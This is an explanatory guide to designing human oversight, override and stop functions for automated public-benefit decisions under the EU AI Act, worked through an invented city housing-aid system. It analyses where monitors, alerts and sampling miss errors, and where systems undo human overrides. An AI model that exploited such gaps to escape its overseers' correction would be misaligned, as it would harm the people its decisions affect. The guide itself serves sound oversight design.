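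Section 28 also contains no safeguards of its own, so Swedish authorities have to rely on the general rules on hearing the parties, correcting decisions and appeals. It is doubtful whether these rules are enough after SCHUFA, because the CJEU requires a right to human intervention by the body responsible for the decision, and an appeal to a court does not provide that.

Article 47 of France's Data Protection Act allows public authorities to make fully automated individual decisions if the processing does not involve special categories of data. The decision must state that an algorithm was used, or it is void. The authority must also understand the system well enough to explain to the person how it worked in their case. It may not decide an administrative appeal against the decision by automated means alone.

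French law does not expressly bar automated decisions that involve discretion. But on 12 June 2018 the Constitutional Council accepted the provision on the basis that the algorithm applies rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance. It also ruled that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The invented system may have trouble meeting these conditions because it learned its criteria from past decisions. A version that the city tests and then leaves unchanged is more likely to meet them than one that retrains itself every week, but even the unchanged version may fail if nobody can state what criteria it applies.

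### The order of questions for the housing-aid system

The invented city should answer these questions before it works on the override, because the answers may change what it needs to build.

1. **Does a law authorise this decision to be automated?** The city should identify the exact provision and check that it covers decisions on housing aid by a municipality. A law that permits software to assist caseworkers is not enough. In the SCHUFA case, the Wiesbaden court doubted a German provision for a similar reason: it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.
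2. **Does any part of the decision involve discretion?** Suppose 10 of the 200 daily applications rely on a hardship clause. If national law excludes discretion from automation, the system has to recognise these ten and pass them to a caseworker undecided. It must not refuse them first and leave the caseworker to reverse the refusal.
3. **Are the safeguards in the law, and can the city deliver them?** A right to human intervention needs staff who can reopen a case. The city also has to find out which applications contain health data and whether the law allows the system to use them.

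If the law does not allow the system to decide before a person does, an override function will not make the system lawful. The city can use the system only for recommendations and have caseworkers make all the decisions, provided they have the time and authority to decide for themselves. The system would still be high-risk, and it would save less time than the vendor promised. Otherwise, the city can ask the legislature for a proper legal basis and wait for one.

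If only some cases fail the test, the city can automate the rest, as long as it can separate them reliably. It needs a legal basis even if it automates only the grants, because a grant is also a decision with legal effects. If the system is already running without a legal basis, the city should immediately stop it from issuing decisions and take legal advice on those already sent. National law determines whether those decisions remain valid, and households may have signed leases relying on a grant.

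## Choosing when and how people step in

If the law allows a system to make decisions, the public body still has to choose when people check them. Caseworkers could approve each decision before it takes effect, monitor decisions as the system issues them, or review some of them afterwards. Article 14(3) requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but the Act does not specify how to weigh these three criteria.

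### Applying "commensurate" to each kind of decision

The criteria are easier to apply to one kind of decision at a time than to a whole system. The invented city's software grants and refuses aid with the same autonomy, but the risks differ. A household wrongly refused aid may lose its flat, while one wrongly granted aid may have to repay it.

**Risk.** The timing of oversight depends on how probable and severe the harm is and whether it can be undone, because a correction may come too late to help. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, bases how long logs are kept partly on whether a harm is irreversible. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting oversight to the uncertainty of a risk as well as its severity. In the system's first weeks of use, the invented city would not yet know that it makes about six errors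 a day, so the city should start with closer checks and relax them once it has its own figures.

**Autonomy.** Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), says in a guide to Article 14 that verification and governance must be more demanding when people can exercise less oversight over a system. A city that sends refusals without anyone reading them therefore needs to do more testing beforehand than one whose caseworkers read each refusal first.

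**Context.** The same decision can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. For example, a refusal on a Friday afternoon in January may harm a household before the office reopens. It also matters whether the household can recognise the error, because a family will know if it has been refused but may never find out that it is receiving €80 a month too little.

More oversight cannot justify using a bad system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. If caseworkers had to correct 60 of the 200 daily decisions, the city should have the system repaired or stop using it rather than hire more caseworkers.

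### Three kinds of measure

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, groups oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. These names come from the contents list of the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to the British entry for the same draft, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A city that only uses a system can still use the categories to ask a vendor which oversight measures it offers. Human approval before a decision takes effect is a further option that none of the three names covers.

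**Retrospective review** means checking decisions, usually a sample of them, after they have taken effect. It needs records complete enough to reconstruct each decision, a rule for drawing the sample, and a way to reopen a case. The EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes.

In the invented city, a random 10% sample would be 20 decisions a day. It would contain an average of 0.6 of the six wrong decisions, and none on about 53% of days. If reviewers took 15 refusals and five grants instead, they could expect about 1.3 wrong decisions a day for the same effort. They should still draw the cases at random within each group, because otherwise they will find only the kinds of error they already suspect.

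Sampling misses most individual errors and finds the rest late. It works better for faults that repeat. If one sampled refusal shows that the system counts child benefit as wages, the city can search for every other affected household. Baum and Laux call this kind of oversight asynchronous and point out that it corrects the system's future behaviour, not the decision at hand. The city therefore also has to make sure someone reopens the old cases.

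**Alert-triggered intervention** sends selected decisions to a person. It needs a signal that something may be wrong, a threshold, and someone available to respond. In a welfare example from the EDPS, the system should alert a person, and hand over the case when necessary, if income records conflict with the applicant's declaration or there is undocumented hardship. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will do this by themselves. A system may register high uncertainty but have no way to pass the case on.

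This kind of measure misses errors that the system makes with high confidence. Suppose the invented system flags the 20 decisions with the lowest confidence scores, and these include three of the six wrong ones. Caseworkers would then find an error in 15% of the files they open, compared with 3% in a random sample. The other three would go out without an alert because their confidence scores were too high to trigger one. Alerts based on other criteria can catch some of these. For example, the city could flag every refusal to a household with an eviction notice. A lower threshold for alerts would also catch more errors, but people learn to dismiss alerts when too many are false.

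**Continuous monitoring** means someone watches the system while it runs. It needs a live display and staff who are on duty whenever the system is making decisions and have the power to stop it. It works well for sudden failures. If the invented system had issued its usual 50 refusals by ten in the morning, a person watching the count could halt it before the afternoon.

The same person would probably miss a single wrong refusal, because a count does not show what is in a file. Slow changes, such as one more wrong refusal each week, are also hard to see from day to day. Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and the EDPS adds that vigilance declines when errors are rare. They are rare in the invented city, where 97% of what the monitor sees is correct.

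Because the three measures miss different errors, a public body will usually need more than one. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight: real-time correction of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns over days or weeks, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. A caseworker who notices something odd in one file can then report it to the people who monitor patterns.

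### The reaction-time test

Any measure that works after a decision has gone out must work fast enough. The contents list of the draft standard has a heading for "reaction timeframe" just before the one on selecting measures, which is a sensible order. The Act has no formula for this, but a public body can use a simple test:

*time to detect + time in the queue + time to decide + time to undo < time until the harm becomes irreversible*

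All five times should be measured in clock hours, because a household's deadline keeps running while the office is closed. Undoing a decision has to include undoing its consequences. In the invented city, this could mean sending a new letter, restarting the payment and telling the landlord that the money is coming.

Suppose a refusal in the invented city becomes irreversible after 48 hours, when the landlord gives the flat to someone else. An alert reaches the office after one hour, the case waits 20 hours, a caseworker reviews it for a quarter of an hour, and undoing it takes two hours. The total is 23.25 hours, so the refusal passes. Two other cases fail with the same staff and software:

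| Hours | Refusal on a Monday | Refusal on a Friday | Family without shelter tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Queue | 20 | 68 | 20 |
| Decide | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Undo | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **23.25** | **71.25** | **23.25** |
| Until irreversible | 48 | 48 | 3 |
| **Result** | **Passes** | **Fails** | **Fails** |

In the Friday case, the system sends the refusal at 3 p.m. and the alert arrives at 4 p.m., but no caseworker opens the file until Monday at noon. By then, the landlord's Sunday afternoon deadline has passed. Either a weekend rota or holding Friday's refusals until Monday would solve this.

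In the last case, the system refuses a family at 5 p.m. and the shelter closes at 8 p.m. Even with no queue, the alert, review and reversal would take 3.25 hours, which is longer than the three hours available. Faster caseworkers would barely shorten the process, so a person has to approve the refusal beforehand.

The test also shows where the city can save time. In the Monday case, the queue accounts for 86% of the total. Cutting the review from 15 minutes to five would save only ten minutes, and the EDPS cites research from aviation showing that time pressure can worsen automation bias. The city would do better to limit the queue. With a deadline of 48 hours and the other times unchanged, no case may wait in the queue longer than 44.75 hours.

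That limit has to hold for slow cases as well as typical ones. The EDPS suggests measuring operators' average reaction time, but an average can hide long delays. If nine households wait 16 hours and a tenth waits 56, the tenth loses its flat even though the average wait is 20 hours.

The test assumes that somebody detects the error, so passing it does not mean that the oversight works. If alerts catch only two of the four wrong refusals in the invented city, two households get their aid back within a day and the other two may never get it. The city therefore needs to know both how quickly it corrects errors and how many it finds.

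### Should a person approve every decision?

In its guide, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many decisions. It advises against human-on-the-loop oversight, which it describes as intervention after the event, because the effects on fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the Digital Omnibus, which left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

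One of the guide's two worked examples is especially relevant to the invented city because it covers a system for granting aid to families. AESIA concludes that a public official must validate each amount the system proposes, using the family's economic and social information, because the system only makes proposals, so no immediate decision is needed, and because the decision seriously affects the family. The first reason does not apply to a system that a city bought to issue decisions by itself, but the second applies fully, since losing its home affects a family in the same way whether the software proposed the refusal or issued it.

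Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who must click "approve" before anything happens, but does not really judge the case, does not meet this definition. Baum and Laux conclude that well-prepared monitoring may protect people better than perfunctory approval.

They also see a conflict of roles, because someone who has to approve each decision is part of the process and may lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. They concede that monitoring can be harder than approving, because it demands sustained attention without regular involvement in the decisions.

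Their argument is conceptual, and it compares good monitoring with bad approval. To test it fairly, the invented city should also consider good approval. Suppose a caseworker who spends 15 minutes on a refusal recognises three of the four wrong ones, while a caseworker who approves all 200 decisions at two minutes each recognises only one. These detection rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the arrangements differ:

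| Arrangement | Wrong refusals sent | Wrong refusals never corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty approval of all 200 decisions | 3 | 3 |
| Careful review of all 50 refusals after sending | 4 | 1 |
| Careful approval of all 50 refusals before sending | 1 | 1 |

Baum and Laux are right about the first two rows. Careful review afterwards leaves one household without its aid, compared with three under hasty approval, although one more household receives a wrong letter at first. This only helps if the corrections arrive in time. Families without shelter tonight would be better off even with hasty approval, because it stops one wrong refusal before it is sent, which later review cannot do.

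The last two rows support AESIA. The caseworkers do the same amount of work and recognise the same errors, but approval beforehand spares three households a wrong refusal. Changing a draft may also be easier than admitting that the city has already sent a wrong letter. A public body that has the capacity to review its refusals carefully should normally do so before they take effect.

AESIA's recommendation is less convincing for grants. If caseworkers in the invented city had to approve grants as well as refusals, 148 households a day would wait longer for money they are entitled to, so that the city could stop at most two wrong grants. The extra 150 files would also leave caseworkers less time for refusals, which could make their approval hasty.

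### Automatic grants and approved refusals

This comparison leads to a mixed design, in which the invented system would issue the 150 grants by itself and send the 50 proposed refusals to caseworkers to decide. There would be a human on the loop for grants and in the loop for refusals. The city would still need a legal basis for automating the grants.

The city has to define "refusal" broadly. A household that applies for €400 a month and receives €250 has been partly refused, even if the letter uses the word "granted". The same is true if the system approves aid for six months instead of twelve or attaches a condition that the household cannot meet. If only outright refusals went to a caseworker, the system could still make harmful decisions that no caseworker saw.

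Grants need retrospective review because few households will complain about a wrong grant. A random sample of 15 grants a day would contain a wrong one about once every five working days. The reaction-time test also applies here, with a longer deadline. A wrong grant that the city discovers before the second monthly payment costs the household little. If the city discovers it after a year, the household may face a debt of several thousand euros and a lease it can no longer afford. The sample should therefore come from recent grants.

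Requiring a person to approve refusals causes delay, which can itself do harm. A human decision does not help the family that needs a bed by 8 p.m. if its file waits in the queue for 20 hours. The city should review such cases first and decide in advance what happens if no caseworker is free. Where the law allows it, one night of provisional accommodation would be a sensible default, because a wrong refusal could leave children on the street, while a wrong grant would mean only that the city pays for one night.

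The caseworkers who approve refusals should not be the only people watching the system. They see 50 files a day but none of the grants, so they would not notice if the system began to grant aid too freely. When the same person approves decisions and monitors the system, Baum and Laux recommend an independent overseer at another level. In the invented city, a colleague outside the approval team could track the daily numbers of grants and refusals and the sample results.

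AESIA leaves the choice of autonomy level to the deployer but expects the provider to build the necessary mechanisms. If the software can issue decisions but not hold them, the city needs the provider to change the product and should ask for this before signing the contract.

### When real-time intervention is not feasible

Sometimes nobody can step in before the harm occurs, even in a well-run office. The EDPS gives the example of a system that identifies people for arrest and search. An officer may later recognise a mistake and release the suspect, but only after the arrest has taken place. The draft standard has a heading for cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

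In a benefits office, the obstacle to stepping in is usually organisational. The invented system's letters need not go out within seconds of the decision, so the city can hold them until someone has checked the doubtful ones. Baum and Laux still count this as synchronous oversight, however many hours pass, because a person can change the decision before it takes effect.

Some systems have to act before a person could correct them. Baum and Laux discuss a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. People can still adjust how sensitive the brakes are, perhaps within limits set by law, and change the setting after seeing how the car behaves. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight. It differs from ordinary design because people keep revising the limits for a system already in use.

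A public body can set limits of this kind too. The invented city could bar the system from refusing anyone who reports having nowhere to sleep that night and require it to pass the application to a caseworker. The rule would work at any hour, but only if the application form includes a question about this and the applicant understands it. The city should therefore regularly check for urgent cases the rule has missed.

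Limits set in advance are unlikely to satisfy Article 14 by themselves, because people must be able to oversee and stop the system while it is in use. The city also needs someone who monitors the limits and can halt the system if they fail. If none of the three options (holding a decision, approving it or limiting it in advance) reduces the risk enough, the city should not automate that decision.

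### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems. Under the Act's definition, which the draft standard on logging repeats, these systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. One example is a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people.

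The deployer may not take any action or decision based on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system may still produce a match by itself.

Suppose a city compared visitors' faces at its swimming pools with a list of people banned for violence, and that data protection law allowed this, which is doubtful. Two trained employees would each have to confirm a match before anyone turned the visitor away. Recital 73 says that the two may come from the same organisation or different ones, and that one may be the person operating the system. It also says that the check should not cause unnecessary delays, and that automatic logs of the separate verifications can be enough.

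The word "separately" in Article 14(5) is important. If each employee wrongly confirms one in ten false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only one in a hundred. If the second employee just follows the first one's answer, the rate stays at one in ten. The EDPS distinguishes between sequential checks, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, and parallel checks, in which neither knows what the other decided. Parallel checks fit the wording of Article 14(5) better. Even then, the mistakes will not be fully independent, because both employees may be looking at the same blurred photograph.

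The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force that is short of staff cannot waive the requirement without such a law. The other requirements of Article 14 continue to apply.

Article 14(5) does not cover benefits. It is the only paragraph of Article 14 that expressly prohibits acting on an output before people have confirmed it, which suggests the legislators did not mean to require prior approval for every high-risk system. AESIA's recommendation for aid decisions is therefore best read as good practice, not a general legal requirement.

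The EDPS would nevertheless extend the two-person principle to decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. Taken literally, its checklist would cover all 200 daily decisions in the invented housing office. More realistically, the office could have two caseworkers independently assess any refusal that could leave a family homeless, and agree in advance who decides if they disagree.

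## Designing the override and the stop function

A caseworker who finds a wrong refusal in time can help the household only if the software lets the caseworker correct it. The EDPS's list of flawed assumptions about oversight includes the belief that overseers have suitable means to make such corrections. The EDPS finds that controls are often slow or unclear and that many systems give automation priority over manual input.

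The contents list DIN published for the draft standard on human oversight has separate headings for four functions: disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition", here meaning stopping the system without causing new harm. These correspond to the powers in Article 14(4)(d) and (e).

### What each intervention has to do

Which function a caseworker needs depends on how far a decision has got. Suppose the invented city's system issues refusals by itself but holds each letter for two hours. During those two hours, a caseworker can disregard or override the refusal. Once the letter has gone out, the caseworker has to reverse it. A stop affects all the decisions that would have followed. The city could specify the functions like this:

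| | Disregard | Override | Reverse | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who triggers it | The caseworker on the file | The caseworker on the file | Any caseworker on duty | Any overseer, alone |
| What the screen shows | The documents, the output and its reasons | The same, with a field for the new decision | Everything the decision has set off so far | What will halt and what will continue |
| What the system does | Withdraws its output and leaves the case undecided | Replaces its output with the human decision | Cancels the decision and undoes its effects | Issues no more decisions |
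| Connected systems | Receive nothing | Receive only the human decision | Receive corrections and confirm them | Keep paying existing aid; hold unsent refusals |
| Who is told | The team that will decide the case | The household, in a single letter | The household and every office that acted on the refusal | All caseworkers, the management and the provider |
| What the log keeps | The output and why the caseworker rejected it | Both decisions | Both decisions and each confirmed correction | Who stopped the system, when, why and what was pending |

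When a caseworker disregards an output, the application is left without a decision, so someone has to take over the file. If the software merely hides the system's refusal, the application can drop out of the system's queue without entering a caseworker's. Caseworkers also need a function that lets them choose not to use the system at all. For example, a caseworker who knows that a couple has just separated, which the form does not ask about, should be able to take their application out before the system decides it.

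**Override.** The caseworker needs to see what the system relied on. The EDPS recommends showing a plain-language summary of the reasoning and a confidence score. AESIA also recommends counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the outcome. If the screen shows that the invented system would have granted aid for an income below €2,100, and the payslip shows €1,900, the caseworker can quickly spot the error. The EDPS warns that colours can lead people to accept a decision hastily, so a green "confirm" button beside a red "override" button is a poor choice.

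**Reverse.** Cancelling a refusal does not grant the aid, so the function should let the caseworker cancel the old decision and enter the new one in a single step. Reversing a grant needs more care, because national law may protect people who relied on it. In Germany, for example, section 45 of Book X of the Social Code restricts the withdrawal of unlawful decisions that favour the recipient. The software should send such cases to someone who can hear the household first.

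AESIA says that the system should log both the action it proposed or carried out and the action that the responsible person finally carried out. Many databases overwrite the old value. If the invented city's caseworkers corrected all four wrong refusals in a day, an overwritten database would show 154 grants and 46 refusals, and the system would appear to have made no wrong refusals. The city could not count the errors or show the provider what had gone wrong.

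Each entry should also include the time, the caseworker, the reason and the software version. The draft European standard on logging has a heading for events that help the deployer monitor the system, and overrides would clearly fit under it.

### Why "off" is rarely the safe state

Cutting the power is a safe way to stop many machines, but people depend on a public service continuing. If the invented city grants aid to 150 households each working day, usually for twelve months, about 37,000 households receive payments at any time. Switching everything off just before the monthly payment run would protect four households a day from a wrong refusal but leave about 37,000 without their rent money.

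ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), a draft international specification, defines a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". By this definition, switching a system off is unsafe if it causes missed rent payments. The draft also counts uncertain states as unsafe. If the city has stopped the system but nobody knows whether tonight's payment file has gone out, the system has not yet reached a safe state.

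For the invented system, a safe stop would work as follows:

- Payments that the city has already approved continue at their current amount.
- New refusals stay on hold, including letters that are already waiting at the printing service.
- New applications go to caseworkers, with the most urgent first.
- Aid that is due for renewal continues until a person has decided, if the law allows this. Otherwise it would simply expire, and the stop would have the same effect as a refusal.

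The right safe state after a stop depends on the fault. If the system has been paying wrong amounts, the city should go back to the last amounts it knows to be correct, because keeping the current payments would continue the error. A smaller stop that holds back only refusals also helps, because a caseworker who suspects a fault but can't prove it will use it more readily than a stop that halts the whole office.

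AESIA wants every system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan for restoring the service. The plan has to include numbers. Suppose the invented city has 12 caseworkers who can each decide ten applications a day by hand. They would decide 120 of the 200 that arrive each day, so 400 households would be waiting after a five-day stop. After the restart, the caseworkers would need more than three days to clear that backlog, even if they did nothing else. The plan should therefore list the staff the city can borrow from other offices and set the number of days after which it will borrow them.

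**Stopping and restarting.** One person should be enough to stop the system. The EDPS recommends giving operators a formal "stop-the-line" authority that they can use without fear of reprisal when they suspect a systemic problem. Restarting can require more people, because a wrong restart lets the errors resume, while a wrong stop mostly causes delay. When the system restarts, it must not send the refusals on hold until a caseworker has checked whether the fault affected them.

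### One wrongful refusal, from alert to payment

In the invented city, a mother of two applies to renew her aid of €400 a month. Her employer has just paid her €1,800 in back pay, and the system counts this as regular monthly income.

1. **Monday, 11 a.m.** The two-hour hold ends and the refusal goes out. The payment system cancels the €400 due on Thursday. The heating-aid office, whose subsidy depends on housing aid, automatically ends that as well.
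2. **Monday, 11 p.m.** A nightly check compares the income in each refusal with tax records. It finds a large difference and raises an alert.
3. **Tuesday, 9 a.m.** A caseworker opens the file, sees the payslip beside the figure that the system used, and recognises the back pay.
4. **Tuesday, 9.15 a.m.** The caseworker selects "reverse", grants €400 a month for twelve months and chooses "one-off income" as the reason. Before the caseworker confirms, the screen lists what will change: the decision letter, Thursday's payment and the heating subsidy.
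5. **Tuesday, 9.16 a.m.** The software logs both decisions and marks the case as decided by a person, so that no automatic run can change it. It sends the corrections to the connected systems, and sends the mother a new letter and a text message.
6. **Tuesday, 10 a.m.** The payment system confirms the €400. The heating-aid system rejects the correction because it has already closed the account. The task stays open on the caseworker's screen until a colleague in that office restores the subsidy on Wednesday.
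7. **Friday.** The bank confirms that the money has arrived, and the software closes the case.

The caseworker reversed the refusal after about 22 hours, but the mother still depended on steps 6 and 7. If the software had closed the case at step 5, nobody would have noticed the missing heating subsidy. If the alert had come on Friday, after the payment run, the city would have needed a way to pay her at once. Adding the €400 to next month's run would have been correct in the accounts, but the money would have arrived too late for her to pay the rent.

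The caseworker should also report the cause, because the system has probably made the same mistake with other households that received one-off income.

### Reversing 900 decisions after a faulty update

Suppose the provider updates the invented system on a Monday morning. The new version refuses 80 applications a day instead of 50, but nobody checks the count until Friday at noon. By then, it has made 900 decisions and refused 360 applications, compared with 225 at the usual rate.

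Going back to the previous version corrects only future decisions. To repair the past ones, the city could proceed as follows.

1. **Stop the harm.** An overseer stops the system. The city also suspends the effects of all 360 refusals where the law allows it, so that households that already receive aid continue to get it.
2. **Find the decisions.** The city selects every decision that the faulty version made. This takes minutes if the log includes the version number. Without it, staff have to work from dates, which is unreliable if the provider installed the update in stages.
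3. **Run the cases again.** The previous version decides all 900 applications in a test copy that cannot send letters or change payments. Suppose 755 outcomes stay the same, 140 refusals become grants and five grants become refusals.
4. **Let caseworkers decide the 145 cases that differ.** At 15 minutes each, this takes about 36 hours, or roughly a day for five caseworkers. Reviewing all 900 would take 225 hours. Households facing eviction come first.
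5. **Undo the consequences in bulk.** The software first corrects ten cases, and staff check the letters and payments. It then corrects the rest.

Letting the previous version reverse the 140 refusals by itself would be quicker. At its usual error rate, only about two of the new grants would be wrong. But the reversals would also be automated decisions, so they would need the same legal basis as the original ones. If there were 9,000 decisions instead of 900, the city might have no better option. The five households that would lose their aid should get an individual review in any case, because they may have signed a lease.

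The bulk function must be safe to run twice. If it fails after 80 cases and someone restarts it, those 80 households must not receive a second payment. It must also skip any case that a caseworker has already corrected. The city should keep the faulty decisions out of the training data for later versions, which could otherwise learn the error.

This method finds only what the update changed. The previous version would have made about 27 errors in 900 decisions, and the updated version would repeat most of them. Ordinary oversight still has to catch those repeated errors.

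The EDPS recommends analysing the root cause afterwards and reviewing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes. In the invented city, the review should cover why nobody looked at the count for four days.

### Design faults and how they show

An override function can look complete in a demonstration and still fail in use. Five faults are worth checking for.

**The next automatic run can undo an override.** For example, a caseworker grants aid on Tuesday, and overnight the system recalculates the case from the same wrong income figure and refuses it again. Signs of this fault include a refusal soon after a grant, or the same case appearing twice in the override log. The software should lock human decisions and send the case to a person if new facts arrive.

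The same fault can be deadly in other settings, and the EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had countered it. Pilots who knew too little about the software struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

**Disagreeing takes more clicks than agreeing.** If confirming a refusal takes one click while overriding it takes six and a written explanation, a tired caseworker has a reason to confirm. Counting the clicks is enough to find this fault, though override rates that fall when the office is busy may also be a sign of it. The city needs to know why caseworkers override decisions, but a short list of reasons is usually enough, and the software can also ask for a reason when they confirm a refusal.

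**The system treats silence as consent.** With a human on the loop, a decision takes effect by design if nobody intervenes. Recording that silence as approval is a fault. The log should mark files that nobody opened as "not reviewed" rather than "reviewed". A refusal that has triggered an alert should also stay on hold until someone has looked at it, even after the two hours have passed.

**The stop needs three signatures.** The hypothetical system makes about 25 decisions an hour, so if it takes four hours to find the third manager, the system issues another 100 decisions. This fault shows up as a long delay between the first report of a problem and the stop. It may also show up as workarounds, such as caseworkers warning each other about the system by email but never halting it.

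**The override corrects the record but not the payment.** The case file shows a grant and the household has a letter confirming it, but no money arrives. Caseworkers cannot see this fault on their screens, but the city can find it by comparing the case register with the payment records every day.

### What overseers asked for in co-design workshops

Few studies have asked overseers to design these functions. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with four groups of three people from computer science and psychology, all with grading experience. The participants oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests, then built paper models of the interface they wanted.

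Most participants began by regrading the tests and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some said that the layout had drawn them back into their old habits. Full regrading was almost impossible because they had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Caseworkers with heavy caseloads may well face the same problem.

The groups changed the interface in several ways:

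- Two groups left out the accept or reject decision for each test and kept only a button to finish the task.
- One group separated finding errors from correcting them.
- All four groups added ways to sort or group the tests, for example to bring up borderline cases.
- Some participants wanted to see at once how an intervention changed the overall results.

One participant looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience than the others in the group. This suggests that the invented city should show its caseworkers how many households received aid because of their corrections.

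The city should not copy all of these ideas. Removing the "accept" button makes sense when overseers look for errors in a large set of decisions already in effect, such as the 150 daily grants, but it does not work where a person has to approve a refusal before it goes out. One group wanted overseers only to request a new evaluation from the AI instead of changing the grade themselves. In a housing office, this would leave the decision with the system and would not be an override under Article 14(4)(d).

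The workshops were small, the participants were aged 20 to 32, and grading is not urgent. Faas and colleagues did not test whether the new designs help people find more errors. Their results are therefore a good source of ideas to try out with the city's own caseworkers. The EDPS recommends usability tests with representative operators, including a record of any unexpected reactions.

### Who builds what

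The provider has to build the functions that depend on the system's internals. For the invented city, these are the hold on refusals, the override, the reversal, the stop, the bulk function and the log. AESIA also expects the provider's manuals to describe how the deployer can interrupt the system. According to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German technology association VDE, the provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. A buyer can ask for this assessment before signing.

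The city can add measures around the system, such as its own alert rules, the manual queue, the weekend rota and the continuity plan. The contents list from DIN has a heading on limits to residual risk in connection with deployers' measures. This suggests the final standard will restrict how much a provider can leave to deployers.

The provider and the city can easily fail to assign responsibility for connections to other systems. The provider can program its software to send a correction, but the city's payment system has to accept it, and a different company may have built that system. If neither company's contract mentions the connection, the reversal will correct the record but not the payment.

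### What to write into the contract

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a template that public buyers can attach to a contract. It is a working document, not the Commission's official position. *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, the Commission's page for public buyers, also offers a commentary and a light version for AI that is not high-risk. A city buying a housing-aid system therefore needs the full version.

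Article 7 of the clauses, on human oversight, mostly repeats Article 14 of the AI Act. A city that signs it unchanged gets a contractual right to what the law already requires, with no more detail. The detail belongs in Annex F, which the template leaves blank and applies only if the buyer includes an optional clause. The invented city should include that clause and describe each function in the annex, with deadlines. For example, the annex could say, "A reversal reaches the payment system within one hour, and the caseworker sees a confirmation."

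Several other clauses need attention:

- **Delivery.** Under the template, delivery takes place when the supplier informs the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions. The city should add that it accepts the system only after its own test.
- **Testing.** Under Article 2, the supplier must test the system in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. The city should ask, because a reversal that works on the supplier's computers may fail with the city's payment system.
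- **Logs.** Real-time access to the logs is optional in Article 5. The city needs it to watch the daily counts and to find decisions by version.
- **Updates.** The supplier must renew the documentation at least after each "Substantial Modification". A small update can still cause 900 faulty decisions without counting as substantial. The city should require notice of every update and the right to return to the previous version.
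- **Repairs.** Article 13 obliges the supplier to bring a faulty system back into conformity, but does not mention decisions that the system has already made. The city should add help with bulk reversal.
- **Audits.** Article 20 allows an audit once a year and after any substantial modification, and obliges the supplier to remedy the defects. The city can use the audit to repeat its acceptance test.

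Under Article 21, the supplier gets no extra fee for work that results from the clauses unless the parties agree otherwise. This is another reason to put everything in Annex F before signing. A city that builds its own system has no supplier contract, but it can give its developers the same list.

### An acceptance test

AESIA makes the deployer responsible for confirming through acceptance tests that the system meets the requirements. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, propose checks for many parts of the Act, including whether a person can take control at any time and whether the logs reveal tampering. They classify the manual override check as a "control", which in their scheme means assurance through processes and documents rather than a practical test. This is too weak for a public body, because a manual can describe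 a reversal function that fails when used on a real payment.

The invented city should run the test in a copy of its real environment, with connected copies of the payment and letter systems, and let ordinary caseworkers operate the functions. Some items involve breaking something on purpose, a method that Buscemi and colleagues recommend for testing resilience. The city should not launch the system if it fails any item, and should repeat the test after every update. Passing shows that the functions work, but the city needs a separate test to find out whether caseworkers notice the errors.

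| What the city does | The system passes if |
|---|---|
| Takes an application out before the system decides | No letter goes out, and the case appears in a caseworker's queue |
| Overrides a refusal during the hold | The household receives one letter, with the human decision |
| Counts the steps for confirming and overriding | Overriding takes no more steps than confirming |
| Overrides a decision, then starts the nightly run | The human decision is unchanged the next morning |
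| Leaves a refusal unopened until the hold ends | The log shows "not reviewed" |
| Reverses a refusal that has gone out | The next payment file contains the correct amount, including arrears |
| Disconnects the payment system, then reverses a refusal | The screen shows that the payment has failed, and the task stays open |
| Looks up a reversed case in the log | Both decisions appear, with times, reason, caseworker and software version |
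| Tries to change a log entry | The system blocks the change or makes it visible |
| Has one caseworker stop the system at 11 p.m. | The stop takes less than a minute, and no further refusal goes out |
| Starts the monthly payment run during the stop | Every household with approved aid is in the payment file |
| Lets a renewal date pass during the stop | The aid continues, if the law allows it, and the case goes to a caseworker |
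| Restarts the system | The refusals on hold stay there until a person releases them |
| Reverses 900 test decisions in bulk, twice | No household receives a second payment, and earlier human decisions are unchanged |

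## Overseeing AI agents that act in many steps

The override and reversal functions described so far work on a decision that a caseworker can call up on a screen. An AI agent is harder to correct in this way. It is a language model that plans and carries out a chain of actions to reach a goal, using tools such as databases, email and payment software. Some of those actions can do harm before the agent reaches a decision.

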